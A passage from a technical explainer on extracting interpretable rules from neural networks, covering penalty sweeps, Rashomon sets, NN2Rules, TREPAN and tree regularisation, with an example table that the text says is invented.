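Maass and colleagues also show that, for any fixed number of layers, smooth and threshold networks compute the same Boolean functions if the number of units may grow as a power of n and the weights stay within a similar bound. Smooth units still have an advantage on some functions at any depth. The full version of the paper, *A Comparison of the Computational Power of Sigmoid and Boolean Threshold Circuits*, describes one that compares the number of 1s in a list of n² bits with the square of the number of 1s in a list of n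 bits. DasGupta and Schnitger (1996), in *Analog Versus Discrete Neural Networks*, proved that two smooth units can compute a family of Boolean functions for which the number of units in a threshold network must grow at least as fast as log n.

These functions are worst cases, and the proofs don't show how often real data require functions like them. Baluja's experiments suggest that this depends on the task, since extra two-level units recovered the lost accuracy in classification but not in fitting a smooth surface.

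### When the constraint costs nothing

A less expressive network can also be more accurate on new cases, because it is less able to fit chance patterns in the training data. This matters most when there are few examples or their labels are unreliable. Towell and Shavlik gave the same explanation for extracted rules that were more accurate than the networks they came from.

*On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) argues more generally that an accurate simple model is likely to exist when a large enough share of complex models are accurate. The models of a given kind whose error is close to the lowest form the Rashomon set, and their share of all models of that kind is the Rashomon ratio. Suppose the ratio is 1% for a complex kind of model, and a simpler kind has 1,000 members that behave like random draws from the complex kind. The chance that none of the 1,000 is in the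 Rashomon set is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%. If the ratio is one in a million, the chance is 99.9%.

The same paper suggests that the Rashomon set is likely to be large when many different learning methods perform about equally well on the same data without overfitting. Running several standard methods takes less effort than searching for an interpretable model, so it makes sense to run them first. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) adds that noisy data favour simple models, and that a user can act on a suspicion of noise without measuring it. On 19 data sets, the Rashomon ratio fell as decision trees and linear models became more complex.

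Similar scores are still only a hint, and decision trees and linear models differ from networks whose weights take only three values. But very different scores are a useful warning, as on the liver and gallbladder records, where a nearest-neighbour classifier beat the extracted rules by almost 20 points.

### Sweeping the penalty strength

The performance lost by making a network extractable has to be measured for each task. The usual way is to train networks with a range of penalty strengths, each from several random starts, then prune and round every network and extract its rules. Validation examples are used to choose the penalty strength, λ, and a separate test set gives the final figures.

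The following figures are invented, and represent averages over ten random starts on a two-class task where 64% of the cases belong to the more common class. The rules reproduce the rounded network exactly, and fidelity compares them with the network before rounding. The last column gives the share of cases on which the rule sets from two different runs agree.

| λ | Network before rounding | Rules | Fidelity | Conditions | Agreement between runs |
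|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.0% | 71.0% | 74% | 410 | 68% |
| 0.001 | 91.8% | 85.5% | 89% | 120 | 83% |
| 0.01 | 91.0% | 90.4% | 97% | 34 | 93% |
| 0.1 | 88.1% | 88.0% | 99% | 11 | 97% |
| 1 | 64.0% | 64.0% | 100% | 0 | 100% |

At a λ of 0.001, the penalty lowers accuracy by only 0.2 points, but rounding lowers it by another 6.3 because the weights are still far from their targets. At 0.01, the rules are 1.6 points less accurate than the unconstrained network, with 1.0 due to the penalty and 0.6 to rounding. If doubling the number of hidden units raised the penalised network's accuracy from 91.0% to 91.7%, most of that 1.0 would probably be due to a lack of units. At a λ of 1, fidelity and agreement are perfect because every run produced only a default rule.

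Plotting the rules' accuracy and fidelity against the number of conditions shows where shortening the rules starts to reduce accuracy. In this example, going from 34 conditions to 11 lowers accuracy by 2.4 points. The plot also allows a fair comparison with other methods, provided their settings are swept in the same way. Gao and colleagues plot loss against circuit size for the same purpose.

With 500 test examples, an accuracy near 90% has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so a loss of 1.6 points could easily be due to chance. Testing more random starts on the same examples does not remove this uncertainty. Counting the examples on which only one of the two models is right is more informative. If the ordinary network alone is right on 12 examples and the rules alone are right on four, the difference is eight examples, or 1.6 points, with a standard error of 0.8 points.

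### Whether the rules stay the same

El Mekkaoui and colleagues define consistency as the extent to which rules from different training sessions give the same predictions. But two rule sets can agree on every case and still have different conditions. If inputs x₁ and x₂ always have the same value, one run may keep x₁ and another x₂. The difference doesn't matter to someone who only needs a classifier, but a doctor who reads the rules as findings about a disease would draw different conclusions from the two runs.

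It is therefore worth comparing the conditions as well as the predictions. If one run uses conditions A, B and C, and another uses A, B and D, they share two of four distinct conditions, or 50%. Conditions that recur in almost every run are safer to interpret than those that appear in only one.

When many simple models are almost equally accurate (a large Rashomon set), small differences in the starting weights can decide which of them training finds, so the rules may be less stable. The tasks on which requiring extractable rules reduces accuracy least may therefore be the ones on which the rules vary most. Published rule sets can hide this variation. In *Template-Based Algorithms for Connectionist Rule Extraction*, Alexander and Mozer print the rule for US House of Representatives votes that their runs produced most often, so some runs must have produced a different one.

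### Rules for a network that already exists

A bank that already uses a network to decide on loans may need rules for that network, but special training would replace it with a different one. Thrun objected in 1995 that methods that rely on special training, starting weights or architectures do not apply to arbitrary networks.

The objection matters little if the bank is willing to replace the original network with the retrained one or with the rules. Otherwise, fidelity has to be measured against the original network. Suppose the rules agree with the retrained network on 99% of cases, and the retrained network agrees with the original on 93%. The rules may then disagree with the original on up to 8% of cases, and these may include the mistakes an inspector is looking for.

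Thrun's own method, validity-interval analysis, leaves the network unchanged. To prove a rule such as "if x is between 0.6 and 1, the output is on", a program can assume x is in this range and the output is off, and work out which activations are still possible. Suppose this range of x forces a hidden unit's activation to be at least 0.8, while the output can be off only if the activation is below 0.5. No activation meets both conditions, so the rule holds for every x in the range. The program passes such limits forwards and backwards through the layers using linear programming, which finds the largest and smallest values a weighted sum can take.

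The method can fail to prove a true rule if it sets limits on each unit's output separately. For example, if one hidden unit outputs x and another outputs 1 − x, their sum is always 1. But if the method uses only the fact that each output lies between 0 and 1, it has to allow for any sum from 0 to 2.

Matching weight templates takes much less computation, because it only compares a unit's weights with those of candidate rules. A unit with 20 inputs has about 46 billion possible M-of-N rules, but if each input is −1 or 1, Alexander and Mozer need to check only 110 templates to find the closest. Their method assumes that hidden units are nearly two-state, which an ordinary network doesn't guarantee.

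On promoters, Alexander and Mozer's single rule, which requires 5 of 13 listed nucleotides, was 87.6% accurate, compared with 94.2% for the network. On the House votes, the rules were 95.9% accurate and the network 95.7%. On breast cancer, the rules were 95.2% accurate and the network 95.8%, although Alexander and Mozer briefly retrained the output units there after extracting the hidden units' rules. On the second monks problem, the rules expressed "exactly 2" as "at least 2 but not 3" and classified all 432 robots correctly. Those networks were trained with weight decay, so the result is not evidence that templates work as well without special training.

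*NN2Rules* (Lal and Mithal, 2022) extracts rules from networks with ReLU units, the most popular kind today, without needing two-state units. A ReLU unit outputs its weighted sum if that is positive and 0 otherwise. For example, a unit that adds three true-or-false inputs and subtracts 1 outputs 0, 0, 1 or 2 when none, one, two or three inputs are true. Treating the unit as on or off would lose the difference between 1 and 2, so NN2Rules stores the formula x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 1 with the conditions under which it applies. It combines these conditions and formulas layer by layer until it reaches the output.

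The resulting rules agree with the network on every possible input, provided that all inputs are categories, so measurements have to be divided into ranges before training. The main drawback is the number of rules. From networks with hidden layers of only six and three units, Lal and Mithal extracted 12,802 rules for census incomes and 2,064 for the use of contraception. Listing every different positive case in the training data would have taken only 1,793 and 344 entries, though the lists would not have covered new cases. The method did much better on nursery applications, where it needed 280 rules for 6,663 different positive cases. Some of the excess arises because the program, as a shortcut, always considers the inputs in the same order, which splits some rules into several narrower ones.

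Keeping only the rules that apply to at least one training example reduced the census list to 553 rules, which agreed with the network on 99.2% of the test cases. But the shortened list for the nursery data gave the network's answer for only 53.1% of the applications that the network classified wrongly, compared with 87.5% for an ordinary decision tree. Keeping the full list and looking up the rule that applies to each mistake is therefore a better way to study a network's mistakes.

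Lal and Mithal point out that penalties during training could reduce the number of rules their method produces. Exact extraction makes rounding unnecessary, but the result is still readable only if the network is simple.

### Learning the rules directly

Someone who has no existing network to explain can learn rules directly from the data. Iqbal (2011), in *Eclectic Extraction of Propositional Rules from Neural Networks*, gives two objections to training a network first. Growing a tree from the network takes a second round of training, which could have used the original data, and the teacher network is not fully accurate itself. However, a network can label any number of new inputs, and it may have smoothed over wrong labels in the data. Iqbal proposes growing a separate tree for each unit, on the grounds that a single unit is easier to imitate than a whole network. This again requires special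 training, with a logistic slope of more than 100.

Lal and Mithal compared the two approaches on the same data. Their version of TREPAN built a decision tree from the network's outputs on the training examples, without querying it on new inputs. The table gives test accuracy.

| Data set | Decision tree | TREPAN | Network and full rules | Shortened rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census incomes | 84.3% | 84.5% | 85.4% | 85.1% |
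| Contraception | 61.0% | 65.1% | 64.7% | 65.4% |
| Nursery | 97.5% | 97.5% | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Cars | 93.4% | 96.0% | 96.2% | 94.2% |

The network's rules were 1.1 to 3.7 points more accurate than the decision tree, so the network learned somewhat more from the same data. The comparison doesn't show that its rules are better than a tree of equal size, because Lal and Mithal don't give the sizes of the trees, and even the shortened lists have 134 to 553 rules. TREPAN's accuracy was within a point of the network's on three of the four data sets, even though it could not query the network on new inputs, which is its main advantage.

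Earlier comparisons gave mixed results. DR-Net slightly beat three direct rule learners in 2021, C4.5 beat Huynh's extracted rules on four of five data sets in 2012, and Towell and Shavlik's rules beat C4.5 on only one of their two DNA tasks. A direct learner is therefore the natural starting point, because it is simpler to run and may well be more accurate. Training a network to get rules is worthwhile if its rules do better on held-out examples than the direct learner's at a similar size, or if the network itself has to stay in use.

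### A penalty on the size of a tree

A method that falls between direct learning and weight penalties trains a network to behave like a small decision tree. In *Beyond Sparsity*, Wu, Hughes and colleagues (2017) run the network on a set of examples, fit a decision tree to its outputs, and penalise the tree's average path length, which is the average number of yes-or-no questions needed per example. If 80% of examples need one question and the rest need three, the average is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4.

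Wu and colleagues prefer this measure to the number of nodes because it allows complicated logic for a few unusual cases. The tree can therefore have long branches, since asking 20 questions in 1% of cases adds only 0.2 to the average.

A tree changes in jumps when the weights change, so the penalty has no gradient for backpropagation to use. Wu and colleagues therefore train a small second network to estimate the path length from the main network's weights, and use the gradient of this estimate. They train the second network on pairs of weights and true path lengths. They drop pairs from older passes through the data, which may no longer be relevant, and add pairs from random weights and from networks trained without the penalty. With these additions, the method worked on recurrent networks with hundreds of units.

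They first tested the penalty on 500 points on either side of a parabola, with 10% of the labels near the boundary reversed. They varied the strength λ of each type of penalty and plotted predictive performance against path length. Neither squared nor absolute-value decay gave both good predictions and a small tree at any strength, because strong decay left only a straight boundary. The tree penalty produced a boundary of horizontal and vertical steps, which fitted the points well and could be described by a small tree.

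These plots, however, show the network's performance but the path length of a tree that only approximates the network. Wu and colleagues report that decision trees trained directly on the data were noticeably less accurate than their networks. Someone who wants to use the tree itself needs to compare the imitating tree with a directly trained tree of the same path length.

The method suits networks with many layers or a memory, because it does not require sparse weights or two-state units. It is a poor choice when the answer depends on a count such as "at least 10 of 20", because a tree needs at least one branch for each way of choosing the ten. A single tree may also fit badly when different groups of cases follow different logic. *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization* (Wu and Parbhoo, 2019) therefore adds a version that uses a separate small tree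 for each of several regions defined in advance by a person.

### Short rules and their readers

A small tree or a short rule set can still confuse its readers. Wu and colleagues chose path length because it is hard to measure directly how easily a person can work through a model. Neither path length nor rule-set size measures whether people apply the rules correctly or draw the right conclusions from them.

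Alexander and Mozer's rules illustrate the problem. "At least 2 but not 3" is short, but a reader has to count twice and may not notice that it means "exactly 2". Their promoter rule is easy to apply but doesn't explain why any 5 of the 13 nucleotides should be enough. The form of the rules may matter as much as their length. Wu and colleagues cite 2016 work by Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec, who found that decision sets (collections of separate if-then rules) had benefits over other rule-based methods.

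A direct test would give readers the rules and some new cases, and record how quickly and accurately they predict the answers. Readers could also look for an error planted in the rules, or say which change to a case would reverse the decision. The results can change which point on the sweep is best. In the invented example, if readers worked as well with 34 conditions as with 11, the shorter rules would lose 2.4 points of accuracy without helping readers.
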